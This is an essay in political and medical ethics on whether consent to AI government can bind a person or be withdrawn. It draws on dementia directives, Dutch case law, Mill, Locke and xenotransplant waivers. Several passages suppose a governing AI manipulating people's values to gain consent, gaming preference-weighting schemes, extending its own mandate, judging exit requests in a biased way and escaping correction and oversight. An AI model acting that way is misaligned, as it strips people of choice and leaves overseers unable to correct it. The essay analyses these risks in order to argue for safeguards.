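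Buchanan's reply works well for the sister. After ten years of watching an AI govern, she would still have most of her memories and much of her character, so she would be far above a low threshold for being the same person. The reply would be less helpful if an AI could rewrite a person's memories and values in a week. Dementia weakens a person's abilities along with her links to the past, but a woman rewritten this way could be fully capable and have almost no links to her earlier self, so she might be someone else.

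In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska accepts most of Dworkin's ideas but disputes his account of what patients with dementia have lost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin's notion of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to organise her day but still believe that helping others is good. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, describes a patient who no longer has a sense of her life as a whole, and may not form new values, but still cares deeply about certain things. Jaworska thinks such patients can have critical interests, and that their decision-makers should help them live by the values they still hold.

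Jaworska's argument may protect fewer patients than Dresser's. Margo's enjoyment of her days is enough for Dresser, but Jaworska needs evidence that Margo still values something. A patient who wanted to keep living to see her daughter would meet both standards.

This disagreement could matter to the brother if the AI manages every practical detail of his life for ten years, until he can no longer plan for himself. On Dworkin's account, he might then lose the standing to revise his consent. On Jaworska's, his wish to leave would still count if it expressed values he held, and others should help him act on it.

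### The Dutch euthanasia case

Dutch judges have had to address part of this debate. In 2016 a doctor at a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had earlier requested euthanasia in writing. *Mutatis Mutandis on Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* counts five bodies that ruled on the case over the next four years. The Tablet (2020) reports that the woman resisted the procedure, and that the doctor put a sedative in her coffee and later gave her the fatal drugs.

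Prosecutors accused the doctor of murder, arguing that she should have done more to establish that the patient wanted to go ahead. She was the first doctor prosecuted since the euthanasia law of 2002. A court acquitted her in September 2019, and the case then went to the Supreme Court "in the interest of the law", a procedure that clarifies the law without further consequences for the doctor (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020, *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*). One reason for the appeal, according to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation*, was that leading medical opinion seemed stricter than the law, which left doctors uncertain.

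On 21 April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal and quashed the medical disciplinary board's written reprimand of the doctor, as Dutch News' *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient* (2020) reports. A doctor may follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia, but the case must meet all the other legal requirements, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, according to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020).

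The ruling established that a request made with capacity can replace one the patient can no longer make. Doctors may follow such a request but are not obliged to. The ruling would not permit euthanasia for a patient as contented as Margo, because the law also sets requirements for the patient's current state. Dworkin's argument from precedent autonomy has no such requirement. However, in her imagined directive Margo refuses treatment, which is legally different from asking a doctor to end her life.

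The judges left doctors much to interpret. Alliance VITA's *Dutch court approves euthanasia for people with dementia* (2020) quotes the court as saying that a patient's behaviour or words may indicate that her condition does not match the one she described in her request. Cardinal Willem Eijk complained to The Tablet that having to make such judgements would only make doctors more uncertain. Euthanasia of people with advanced dementia is also very rare. Medical Xpress (2020) counts fewer than 20 cases between 2002 and the 2019 trial.

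The case offers little guidance about the siblings, because the patient could no longer make a competent decision. The court did not have to decide what a doctor should do if a patient with capacity tears up her request.

### Changing one's mind with capacity

Dworkin, the best-known defender of precedent autonomy, sides with the later self on that question. The philosopher Zak Kopeikin notes that in *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin lets a person's present autonomy override her precedent autonomy while she is competent. Dworkin would therefore let the sister join, even if she were giving in to temptation, because he counts at least some failures to live by one's settled convictions as exercises of autonomy.

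For Dworkin, autonomy requires the ability to give structure to a continuing life, so a person must have that capacity over time. He doubts that a patient has it if she is lucid only now and then and has contradictory wishes each time. A sister who had asked to join, leave and rejoin every few months might raise a similar doubt, but one who changed her mind once in ten years would not.

The philosopher Jennifer Radden's *Second thoughts* (1994) is about revoking decisions over one's own future. According to Kopeikin, Radden agrees with other writers that the freedom to bind oneself is a central expression of autonomy, but she thinks that changing one's mind is one too. If Radden is right, the sister's friends cannot settle the matter by appealing to autonomy. Holding the sister to her refusal would respect one autonomous choice but frustrate another, so they would need a further reason to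 prefer the earlier one. Clouded judgement would be such a reason, but her judgement is clear.

Giving people full authority to revise their earlier choices rules out a kind of plan that some of them care about. The young Russian wanted above all to make sure that the peasants got the land. If a sane change of mind cancels any promise, he could not use one to protect his ideals from the man he feared becoming. But the middle-aged man also has a life to lead, and he is the one who must live with the result.

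### Choosing for a self one has not yet become

The siblings may not have been able to know what they were choosing when they first chose. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches someone what something is like, in a way that nothing else could, and changes her core preferences or goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that falling in love for the first time can do both.

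Paul argues that people can rationally decide whether to have such an experience only if they value finding out what it is like, whether it turns out good or bad. Her examples include having a child, joining a war and becoming a vampire. In his review of her book, *Transformative Experience*, Bykvist (2015) finds this surprising because, on the face of it, someone could rationally decline to become a vampire based on what she already thinks about it.

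If Bykvist is right, the sister's original refusal may have been rational. She did not need to know what living under an AI government would feel like if she refused because she wanted to make her own decisions. But Paul's argument is a serious problem for her if her reason was a prediction that she would be miserable.

By the time the siblings ask to change, the sister has only watched AI government from outside, so she is still guessing what it is like. The brother has lived both with and without it, so he can use experience that he lacked when he consented. That is a reason to trust his later judgement more than hers, unless life under the AI has impaired it.

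*Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* treats dementia as a transformative experience and argues that the preference changes it causes are legitimate and deserve weight in medical decisions. If experience had turned the brother against AI government, a similar rule would protect him. But the rule would also let an AI gain authority over people by changing them until they welcomed it.

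One could give weight to both the earlier and later selves instead of choosing between them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might have favoured staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might have favoured adopting. He argues that someone in this position should treat herself as a collective of selves with different values and choose on behalf of them all.

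A simple way to do this is to give each self a weight and add up their scores. Suppose that the sister's earlier self rates staying outside at 10 and joining at 0, while her present self rates them at 4 and 9. If the earlier self has weight w and the present self has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

Staying = 10w + 4(1 − w)

Joining = 9(1 − w)

Staying is better only if the earlier self's weight, w, is greater than 1/3. With equal weights, staying scores 7 and joining scores 4.5. If w is 0.2, joining scores 7.2 and staying scores 5.2.

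This makes the idea of fading authority more precise, since w could fall as the sister's connections to her earlier self weaken. But the arithmetic doesn't determine how fast w should fall. The calculation also assumes that a score of 10 means the same to both selves, which is hard to check even between two people who can talk to each other.

An AI could exploit such a method by changing the selves that the method counts. Suppose the sister's earlier self has a weight of 0.5, her present self 0.4 and her future self 0.1. If her future self would rate both options as she does now, staying would still win by 7 to 4.5. But if the AI could make her so devoted that she would rate joining at 100 once she had joined, joining would win by 13.6 to 7.

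Later endorsement can also fail as a test of nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any of them. Pettigrew looks for an alternative based on his method of weighing selves. In the sister's case, any such alternative would need to limit the weight given to a self that the AI had created to win the vote.

### Whose promise is it?

Ten years of living with or without AI government could change a person's values without impairing her capacity to decide. She would then be more like the Russian than like a manic patient. Doctors who hold P, the man with bipolar disorder, to his earlier choice act for someone who will return when the mania passes. If the Russian's wife keeps her promise, she acts for a young man who will not return to approve of it, and the consequences fall on the man she lives with now.

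The sister's friends are in a similar position. They could reasonably remind her of her old reasons or ask her to wait, which would give her earlier refusal some weight without making it decisive. Blocking her for the rest of her life is much harder to justify, because she no longer wants them to and probably never will again.

The siblings could avoid part of the problem by saying whom a promise is made to. Parfit points out that one can promise to help a person and all of that person's later selves, and then no change in that person's character can undermine the promise. The Russian instead asked his wife to make her promise only to his present self. If the friends had made their promise to the sister and all her later selves, the woman who now asks to join would be one of the people they had promised, and she could presumably release them.

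Nothing similar clearly works for whoever makes the promise. Parfit sees some force in the objection that a person can commit only her present self, even if she says that all her later selves will help. This could be a problem for the brother if his freedom to leave depended on the AI's promise. Ten years of updates might change an AI far more than ten years of life had changed him, and it would then be unclear whether the promise still bound the system that governed him.

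## May a person give up the power to withdraw?

Suppose the brother consents to AI government with a clear head and stays the same man in every respect that matters. Ten years later he wants to leave, and the only obstacle is that he signed away the power to do so. He cannot plead illness, manipulation or a change of identity, but he could still object that nobody can give up that power, however freely they agree to do so. Philosophers and lawyers have looked for such limits on consent in slavery contracts, employment, citizenship and medical research. Applying their findings to AI government again requires inference.

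### Mill on selling oneself

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill defends people's right to take risks with their own lives. If someone wants to cross an unsafe bridge, others should warn them but not hold them back, unless the person is a child, delirious or too agitated to reflect. Yet Mill thinks the law is right to treat a contract to sell oneself into slavery as void, even if the person signed it willingly.

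One of Mill's reasons for not letting a man sell himself into slavery is that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Others let a man decide what to do with his life because they value his freedom, and by selling himself he gives up all later use of it.

Mill's other reason is that a man's choice suggests he finds what he chose at least endurable. Each day he stays when he could leave is new evidence that he still does. A slave cannot leave, so his staying is not evidence that he finds slavery endurable.

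A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal could answer the argument from evidence. A superintelligence that understood the brother's idealised values might know how he felt about its government without seeing whether he left. But if nobody could leave, other people would have only the AI's word that its subjects were content. The argument from the purpose of liberty doesn't depend on what anyone knows, so it would apply even to an AI that knew the brother perfectly.

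Mill recognizes that his argument could seem to rule out ordinary contracts that limit people's freedom for years, such as military enlistment or a 25-year mortgage. He replies that the necessities of life continually require people to accept some limits on their freedom, which is different from giving it up altogether. Even so, he suspects that only agreements about money or its equivalent should leave no room for backing out. Wilhelm von Humboldt thought that contracts for personal services should bind for a limited time only and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by saying so. Mill finds this too simple, because someone who has encouraged others to build their lives around a promise, or has had children, owes them something, although he does not necessarily have to keep the promise no matter how much it harms him.

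The brother's contract lies somewhere between a mortgage and slavery. An AI government might leave him free to choose his work, friends and home, perhaps with fewer restrictions than he has now. He could then say he had given up much less than Mill's slave, although he would keep those freedoms only as long as the AI allowed them.

### Promises that courts will not enforce in full

In *Paternalism and the Law of Contracts* (1983), the legal scholar Anthony Kronman examines why the law limits people's power to give up their right to withdraw. If a woman promises to work for a company for five years and quits after two, a court may make her pay for the resulting loss, but it will not order her back to work. Spouses also cannot sign away the right to divorce.

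Kronman distinguishes disappointment from regret. A buyer is disappointed if her new house leaks, because she did not get what she wanted. She feels regret, in his sense, if she gets what she bargained for but no longer values it. He thinks forcing people to carry out plans they have come to reject can damage their integrity and self-respect. Letting them pay compensation instead protects the other party without making them live by values they have abandoned. He explains cooling-off periods differently, as protection against poor judgement at the time of signing.

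A cooling-off period would help the brother if he had signed in a burst of enthusiasm, but not if his values changed in the ninth year. On Kronman's account, he should then be able to leave, though he might have to pay. The payment would need a limit. If the AI had given him medical care worth thirty years of his wages and demanded full repayment before he left, the debt would in practice prevent him from leaving.

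It is harder to say what the sister would owe her friends for breaking her promise never to join AI government. They would lose nothing that money could replace, unless some of them had turned it down themselves to keep her company.

### Locke and the right to renounce citizenship

Two centuries before courts settled on these rules, John Locke thought that one kind of consent lasted for life. The *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from the claim that people are naturally free and come under another's political power only by consenting. Locke distinguishes express consent, which a person declares, from tacit consent, which he infers from acts such as owning land or travelling on the roads. According to section 121, someone who has consented only tacitly may give up his property and join another commonwealth, but someone who has expressly consented remains a subject permanently,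 unless the government collapses or a public act cuts him off.

Under Locke's rule, a person who expressly agrees to join a political society is bound permanently, and so has fewer rights than a person who said nothing. The rule affected few people in Locke's day because, as the Fraser Institute's *The Obligation to Obey Legislation and Its Radical Limits* (2022) points out, the typical subject of William and Mary never signed a contract to join political society. An AI government could use the same rule to bind millions of people permanently by collecting their signatures in an afternoon.

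But Locke had a limited government in mind. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he denies that a person can enslave himself by agreement, because nobody has that kind of power over his own life. He also thinks a people may remove rulers who betray their trust. If nobody could remove the AI, the brother's lifelong consent would lack a safeguard Locke assumed.

Modern law has largely abandoned permanent allegiance. In 1868 the US Congress declared that everyone has a natural right to give up their citizenship, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that no one may be arbitrarily denied the right to change nationality. In practice, the right depends on having somewhere to go. Under the British Nationality Act 1981, a person who renounces British citizenship but acquires no other nationality within six months counts as having remained British. The brother would be in a similar position if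 the AI governed everywhere. He could use his right to leave only if places like his sister's survived and would take him in.

### Leaving a medical study

Researchers have protected the right to leave more strictly than governments have. *The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014) traces how the right to leave a study grew. The Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up after the trial of Nazi doctors, lets a participant end an experiment if continuing seems physically or mentally impossible to him. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki lets participants withdraw at any time without reprisal. This protection matters because many participants are also patients, and may fear that their doctors will treat them worse if they leave. The brother would have more reason to fear reprisal if the AI also controlled his medicine, income and housing.

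Withdrawal is more complicated in a biobank, which stores tissue and health data for future research. Donors let the biobank decide who may use their samples and for what, rather than agreeing to a particular experiment, so Melham and colleagues describe their consent as consent to "a regime of governance". A donor who leaves cannot undo finished studies or pull her data out of published totals. LifeGene, a Swedish biobank, therefore offers three levels of withdrawal. At the first, it stops contacting the donor; at the second, it also stops obtaining new information from her health records; at the third, it stops using her samples and data altogether.

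The brother might likewise want to leave AI government by degrees. The AI could stop making decisions for him, stop collecting information about him, or stop using the information it already had. No form of exit would undo the decisions it had made over the previous ten years.

Article 7(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting was. Withdrawal does not make earlier lawful uses unlawful. If the brother joined by pressing a button, a similar rule would require a button for leaving. But the button would not give him a house and a job outside, so leaving could still be much harder than joining.

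The regulation also allows organisations to process data on grounds other than consent, such as a legal obligation or a public task. Its recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, warn against relying on consent where one side is much more powerful, particularly if that side is a public authority, because the weaker side is unlikely to have agreed freely. A superintelligent government would be far more powerful than any person it governed. By this reasoning, even revocable consent might be too weak a basis for AI government, and the AI would need some further claim to authority.

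### The case for a waiver in transplants from pigs

Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs, tissues or cells into humans, is the closest medical precedent for irrevocable consent meant to protect other people. Surgeons have begun transplanting hearts and kidneys from genetically modified pigs, and a pig virus might infect a recipient and then spread to others. US rules therefore provide for lifelong monitoring, with samples taken before the operation, just after it and then at intervals of up to five years until the patient dies. The samples must be kept for at least 50 years. The rules also cover monitoring family members and other close contacts.

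Monique Spillman and Robert Sade argued in *Clinical Trials of Xenotransplantation* (2007) that such monitoring already removes the right to withdraw in practice. They wanted consent forms to state this and require an explicit waiver. They based this on respect for patients' self-determination, since a patient promised a right they cannot use in practice has not been told the truth about the trial.

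Spillman and Sade (2025), in *Clinical Trials of Xenotransplantation and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, suggest a Ulysses contract as a model. They describe three options a patient could have during the consent process. She could accept the transplant with monitoring that may last for life, decline to join the trial, or agree that surgeons will remove the organ if she withdraws. Removal could kill her and might not eliminate the risk of infection. They also regard these patients as vulnerable because they are desperate. Most are dying and cannot get a human organ, so it is debatable whether the choice is fair. The brother would face a similar choice if the AI offered to cure a fatal illness only in return for his permanent consent.

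Other ethicists think the proposal undermines the case for running the trials. Bobier and colleagues argue in *Xenograft recipients and the right to withdraw from a clinical trial* (2024) that trials may be unjustifiable if they require participants to waive the right to withdraw, and may seriously endanger the public if they do not.

In *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, Denner (2026) objects to the comparison with Ulysses. A psychiatric patient binds herself because she expects an episode of impaired judgement, but a transplant patient expects no such episode. The objection fits the narrower definition of a Ulysses contract better than Spellecy's, which includes people who can still decide. It also applies to the brother, who has no particular reason to expect that he will lose his judgement.

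Denner adds that the dilemma hardly arises in practice, because every transplant patient needs lifelong drugs to prevent rejection and so stays in contact with doctors. A patient who stopped the drugs would lose the organ and die, and would pose no risk to anyone. This argument is more convincing for hearts than for kidneys, since a patient whose pig kidney fails may survive on dialysis. *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* also notes that removing the organ does not necessarily end the need for monitoring.

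Nobody has found a good way to enforce a waiver. Spillman and Sade themselves see few reasonable options short of draconian quarantine laws. *Recommendations for First-in-Human Pig Kidney Xenotransplant Clinical Trials* (Maschke, Gusmano and Gordon, 2025) advises telling patients that they are agreeing to monitoring for a stated period, but letting them stop if they insist. If someone who had stopped developed suspicious symptoms, health authorities could use the powers they have over anyone with a dangerous infection. The advice draws on a four-year study that included interviews with 28 patients awaiting kidneys, 28 transplant experts and 23 specialists in research ethics.

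A similar problem arises in infection-challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* warns that a volunteer who leaves after infection could endanger other people and reports that public health authorities sometimes help plan for this.

The evidence so far makes a lifelong waiver difficult to defend. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports no sign that carefully screened pigs have passed an infection to recipients or their contacts. Its authors still want patients who can comply with lifelong follow-up, but they recommend that countries review their laws regularly. Spillman and Sade would shorten the monitoring period if the evidence justified it. A patient who had irrevocably agreed to the original terms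 could therefore remain bound by a rule that its supporters had dropped.

The brother's departure might endanger others if, for example, he had learned under AI government how to make a weapon. The approach of Maschke and colleagues would be to let him leave, forbid everyone to make such weapons, and investigate him if he seemed to be making one.

A contract could also bind people to leave. Spillman and Sade worry that a brain implant could change its user's personality, so they suggest that trial participants might agree beforehand to have it removed when the trial ends, even if the person they have become objects. One person who had lost such a device compared the experience to losing their identity. Forcing that loss on someone would be a severe case of what Kronman fears. A milder version could suit the brother. He might agree to spend a month outside after his first year under the AI,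 so that he could judge its government from a distance and decide there whether to return.

### Can a people bind itself?

A whole country might try to make its consent to AI government irrevocable. Political writers have long used Ulysses to describe such commitments. In the seventeenth century, Spinoza compared him to kings who tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks the law. Many constitutions similarly make some rules hard to change. Germany's Basic Law goes further and forbids amending a few principles, including human dignity.

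Elster treated constitutions as a form of self-binding in 1979, but he had become sceptical of this idea by *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). A woman who locks up her savings limits herself, but a nation has no single self, and the people who write its constitution may be trying to limit their opponents or successors. Elster draws on the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics only ever try to bind others. If 60 per cent of voters accepted AI government permanently, they would also bind the other 40 per cent, who had not agreed to it.

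Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), doubts that anyone could say which of a people's decisions was the sober one. A drinker who hands over his car keys agrees with his friends about what alcohol does to him. Waldron contrasts him with a woman who has long wavered between two kinds of religious belief. She settles on one, locks up the books that might tempt her back to the other and gives a friend the key. Months later her doubts return and she asks for the key back. If her friend refused, he would be taking sides in an argument, because her doubts are part of thinking about religion and not a symptom of anything. Waldron thinks citizens who disagree about rights are more like her than like the drinker.

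The same would be true of citizens who disagreed about AI government. If a later majority wanted to end it, supporters could call that majority panicked, and the majority could reply that the original voters had been reckless. Waldron also points out that ropes hold Ulysses mechanically, whereas a constitution needs judges to decide what it means, so a people that adopts one hands some of its decisions to others. If the AI interpreted the agreement that gave it power, it would decide the limits of its own power.

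Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, defends constitutional limits because they can give later citizens more control. A rule that elections must take place on schedule stops the current majority from cancelling them, so later majorities can still choose. By this reasoning, a constitution could forbid accepting AI government permanently. It would be harder to justify a ban on ever using it, even for a trial year.

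### Children and later generations

Even if the siblings may give up their own power to withdraw, they cannot give up their descendants' power to do so. Locke says in the *Second Treatise of Government* that a father's promises do not bind his children, who are free to choose which government to join when they come of age. He does allow a father one form of pressure, which is to leave his son land on condition that the son belongs to the same commonwealth. An AI government could apply similar pressure by reserving its medicine for those who stayed.

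In medicine, parents already make lifelong commitments on behalf of their children. A child might receive a pig heart at six and have to accept monitoring until death. *Paediatric xenotransplantation clinical trials and the right to withdraw* says the questions this raises for children are unanswered. *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* recommends that doctors plan for later disagreement, keep withdrawal from research separate from continuing medical care, and support patients as they move to adult services.

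The brother's children would also need a choice of their own when they grew up. Asking them at eighteen might not be enough, because they would have spent their whole lives under the AI and it might have taught them most of what they knew. Some time outside would give them something to compare it with. The sister's children, by contrast, would know the AI's government only from a distance, and her refusal might deny them treatment that the AI could provide.

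In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution and law should therefore expire after nineteen years. He chose that term because mortality tables showed that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in just under nineteen years. Madison replied that some inherited debts pay for projects that benefit later generations, and that regular expiry would cause disorder. A vote on AI government every nineteen years would avoid some of this disorder, because the existing arrangements could continue until voters rejected them. But Jefferson's method would lengthen the term as people lived longer, so an AI that doubled human lifespans would face votes less often.

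### Testing irrevocable consent to AI government

The binding promises that people accept usually have limited scope, limited duration, a purpose that protects others, or a court that can hear complaints, but few have all four. The table compares some of these promises with slavery and permanent consent to AI government.

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Protection of others | Outside court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
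| Employment contract | One job | A set term, but the worker can quit and pay damages | Compensates the employer | Ordinary courts |
| Military enlistment | Most of daily life | A set number of years | Defends the country | Military courts, often with civilian appeal |
| Dutch self-binding directive | The treatment it describes | A stated period | Not its main purpose | A judge must approve compulsory care |
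| Proposed xenotransplant waiver | Medical monitoring | Life | Guards against infection | Ordinary courts |
| Selling oneself into slavery | Nearly everything | Life | None | None that the slave can use |
| Permanent consent to AI government | Whatever the AI decides to govern | Life | Unclear | None, unless one stays independent of the AI |

The brother's contract would be both broad and permanent. Among the older arrangements, only slavery is both. Enlistment is broad but temporary, and the proposed lifelong waiver covers little beyond check-ups and samples.

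He might object that people already make choices they can't reverse, such as donating a kidney. But a kidney donor keeps the right to refuse any later operation, whereas the brother would be giving the AI authority over decisions that neither of them could yet describe.

He could narrow the scope, for example by letting the AI manage only his medical care. This would work only if he could tell what counted as medical care. An AI that controlled his treatment might decide that his job, diet and friendships all affected his health, so someone other than the AI would have to define the boundary.

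A fixed term would help more. Five years of binding consent would resemble military enlistment, and when the term ended, the person could compare life under the AI with life outside it. The term would have to end automatically, because an AI with the power to extend it might keep finding reasons to do so.

Protecting others is the argument most likely to support a longer commitment, but an AI could easily misuse it. The xenotransplant debate suggests asking what danger a person's departure would cause, how good the evidence for it is, and whether a rule that applied to everyone would be enough. If the AI answered that society works better when nobody leaves, it would be describing a benefit to the people who stay, not a harm that the person would cause by leaving.

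An outside court may be the hardest condition to meet, since the other limits depend on someone who can enforce them. Dutch patients can argue their case before a judge who does not work for the hospital. A court that heard the brother's complaint would need to be independent of the AI and able to make it obey.

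## Who would enforce the choice or release the person from it?

Odysseus could trust his crew because they gained nothing by keeping him tied up. They wanted to get home too, and needed their captain once the ship had passed the island. The siblings' enforcer, though, might benefit from refusing to let them go.

### Dividing the crew's work

In psychiatry, several people share the role of Ulysses's crew. The patient and a representative of the treatment team both sign a self-binding directive, as Potthoff and colleagues explain. In the Netherlands, clinicians need a judge's approval to enforce it. Once the patient recovers, she can complain about her treatment or rewrite the document, as Jessica did.

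Swiss doctors must follow an advance directive unless it breaks the law or they have reasonable doubts that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. If they don't follow it, they must give their reasons in the patient's medical record, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*.

An AI government could do all of these jobs itself.

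| Job | Odysseus's ship | Dutch self-binding directive | AI government with no outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the terms | Odysseus, on Circe's advice | The patient and her clinicians | The AI |
| Judging whether a later objection counts | Nobody, because Odysseus ruled it out beforehand | Clinicians and a judge | The AI |
| Enforcing the choice | The crew | Clinicians | The AI |
| Hearing complaints afterwards | Odysseus, once he is free | People outside the treatment team | The AI |
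| Benefiting from enforcement | Odysseus | Mainly the patient | The AI, if it wants people to stay |

Even an unselfish AI could judge unfairly. If it sincerely believed people were better off under its government, it would tend to see the brother's request to leave as a passing shift and the sister's request to join as a considered change of mind.

The earlier figures show how much damage this could do. With p = 0.6, C = 3 and D = 2, the expected loss was 0.36 with a fairly good test of requests and 1.2 with no test. Suppose the AI rejects 95 per cent of the brother's considered requests to leave and accepts 2 per cent of his passing ones. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 0.02 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.95 × 3 = 1.16. The loss is also 1.16 if the AI instead accepts 95 per cent of the sister's passing requests to join and rejects 2 per cent of her considered ones, so in both cases the biased judge is barely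 better than no test.

Each decision might look reasonable on its own. An outside reviewer would be more likely to notice the bias by comparing the AI's approval rates for requests to join and requests to leave, and asking it to explain any large gap.

### Rost's six requirements

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether human institutions could keep a superintelligent authority within its limits. Rost considers a much narrower arrangement than the brother's contract. The AI has authority only over a defined area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and existing governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or end its role and must renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job.

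Rost sets six requirements and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any of them. Rost applies each requirement to an existing institution before applying it to the AI.

| Requirement | What it asks | Existing example | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can it justify its power to the people under it? | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Structural failure that needs new theory |
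| Accountability | Can others see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
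| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' review of draft EU laws | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would occur however people built the AI. Rost traces the most serious failures to an assumption that political theorists had no reason to state, because it had always been true. They assumed *cognitive comparability*, a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. John Rawls, for example, held that citizens must be able to assess the reasons for the use of political power. They can do that only if they can understand those reasons.

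Sentencing software raises a milder version of the legitimacy problem. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program whose developer kept its workings secret, provided they were warned about its limitations. An expert could have understood the program if the developer had disclosed how it worked, but a superintelligence might reason in ways nobody could follow even with full access.

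The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority can be legitimate even if people don't understand its reasoning, provided that obeying it helps them do what they already have reason to do. They can judge it by its record, as people judge central banks. Rost thinks this is the most promising defence of AI government, but sees two difficulties. An AI could change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could influence the measures people use to judge it.

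Subsidiarity fails because a sufficiently capable AI could outperform lower levels of government at almost everything. Legislatures might hand over one area after another, each time for a good reason. The AI might exceed its mandate in a crisis and receive approval afterwards, or the boundaries might be too vague to constrain it. Resilience fails because relying on a single AI creates a single point of failure. Rost suggests that independent reviewers could enforce the mandate's boundaries, and that several AIs could check one another.

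### Why the checks fail together

Human institutions can often survive the failure of one check. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question and replace its governors. These checks work because legislators, with help from economists, can judge the bank's performance themselves. Rost argues that if nobody can independently judge an AI's performance, transparency, the duty to give reasons and the power to punish all weaken at once. Legitimacy and non-domination weaken too, since people cannot contest decisions they cannot evaluate.

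Suppose three reviewers each miss one abuse in five. All three would miss the same abuse only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³) if their mistakes were independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they all relied on the same faulty report. A capacity panel, a court and an ombudsman would therefore give the brother little more protection than a single reviewer if all three depended on the AI's account of his state of mind.

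Rost's standards come from democratic and republican theory, which values power that people can understand and contest. Critics could object that an AI beyond human understanding would inevitably fail them. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, while the sentencing software partly fails the one for legitimacy. Rost also proposes stating the framework's commitments openly and asking whether each failure is the fault of the AI's role or of the theory.

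The mixed results show that the standards can be used to tell good human institutions from bad ones, but not that any superintelligence could have met them. Rost's better answer to critics who would judge a government only by its results is that they too would need an independent way to measure those results and check that the measures captured what people cared about. If only the AI could do this, the critics would have to take its success on trust.

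### Power that the AI never uses

The brother could be unfree even under an AI that had never wrongly interfered with him, according to the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of freedom as *non-domination*. A person is unfree in this sense if someone else has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the example of a slave who behaves as his master would like because he expects his master to step in otherwise, so the master controls him without having to do anything. The brother might likewise stop criticising the AI because it controlled his housing and medicine, even if it had never punished a critic.

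People dominated by a human institution can narrow its mandate or replace its officials. Rost points out that these reforms do not address the source of the problem if the AI dominates people because it is so much more capable than they are. A formal right to overrule the AI would not help unless people could use that right.

Fiduciary theory is more favourable to AI government. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, manages another person's affairs and must act in that person's interests. Evan Fox-Decent argues that a state's authority comes from such a relationship with its people. On this view, people need not have chosen their fiduciary, so an AI could in principle govern people who had never consented. But Rost notes that the arrangement must remain revocable and that people must be able to assess the fiduciary's performance. Otherwise they would have no remedy if it neglected their interests.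 An AI could not defend the brother's irrevocable consent on fiduciary grounds if that consent removed his only remedy.

It matters who holds the power to revoke. If the whole population could dismiss the AI, its authority would be revocable, but the brother could not leave on his own. He would have to persuade a majority, and the AI might be far better at persuasion than he was.

### A world without AGI

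The sister, by contrast, needs someone to keep AI government away from her. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, by kh, a writer on the forum LessWrong, proposes that everyone now alive should be able to move to a world without AGI, which would meet this need. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, which can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people can.)

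The proposal sets aside an entire galaxy in which nobody may build AGI. The only AGI there enforces the ban and takes no other part in human life. People who move wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Nothing outside the galaxy can affect them, and they probably cannot see what happens elsewhere. One way to arrange this is to choose a place so distant that the expansion of the universe keeps signals from arriving, though the settlers might first have to spend a very long time in cryosleep.

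Isolation would protect the sister from recruitment much better than a promise from her friends. It would also make her refusal almost irrevocable, since she could never learn that AI government had gone well or ask to join it. She could not expect rescue either, because under the proposal outsiders would do nothing even if the settlers were about to kill themselves with engineered pathogens or were running a vast torture operation.

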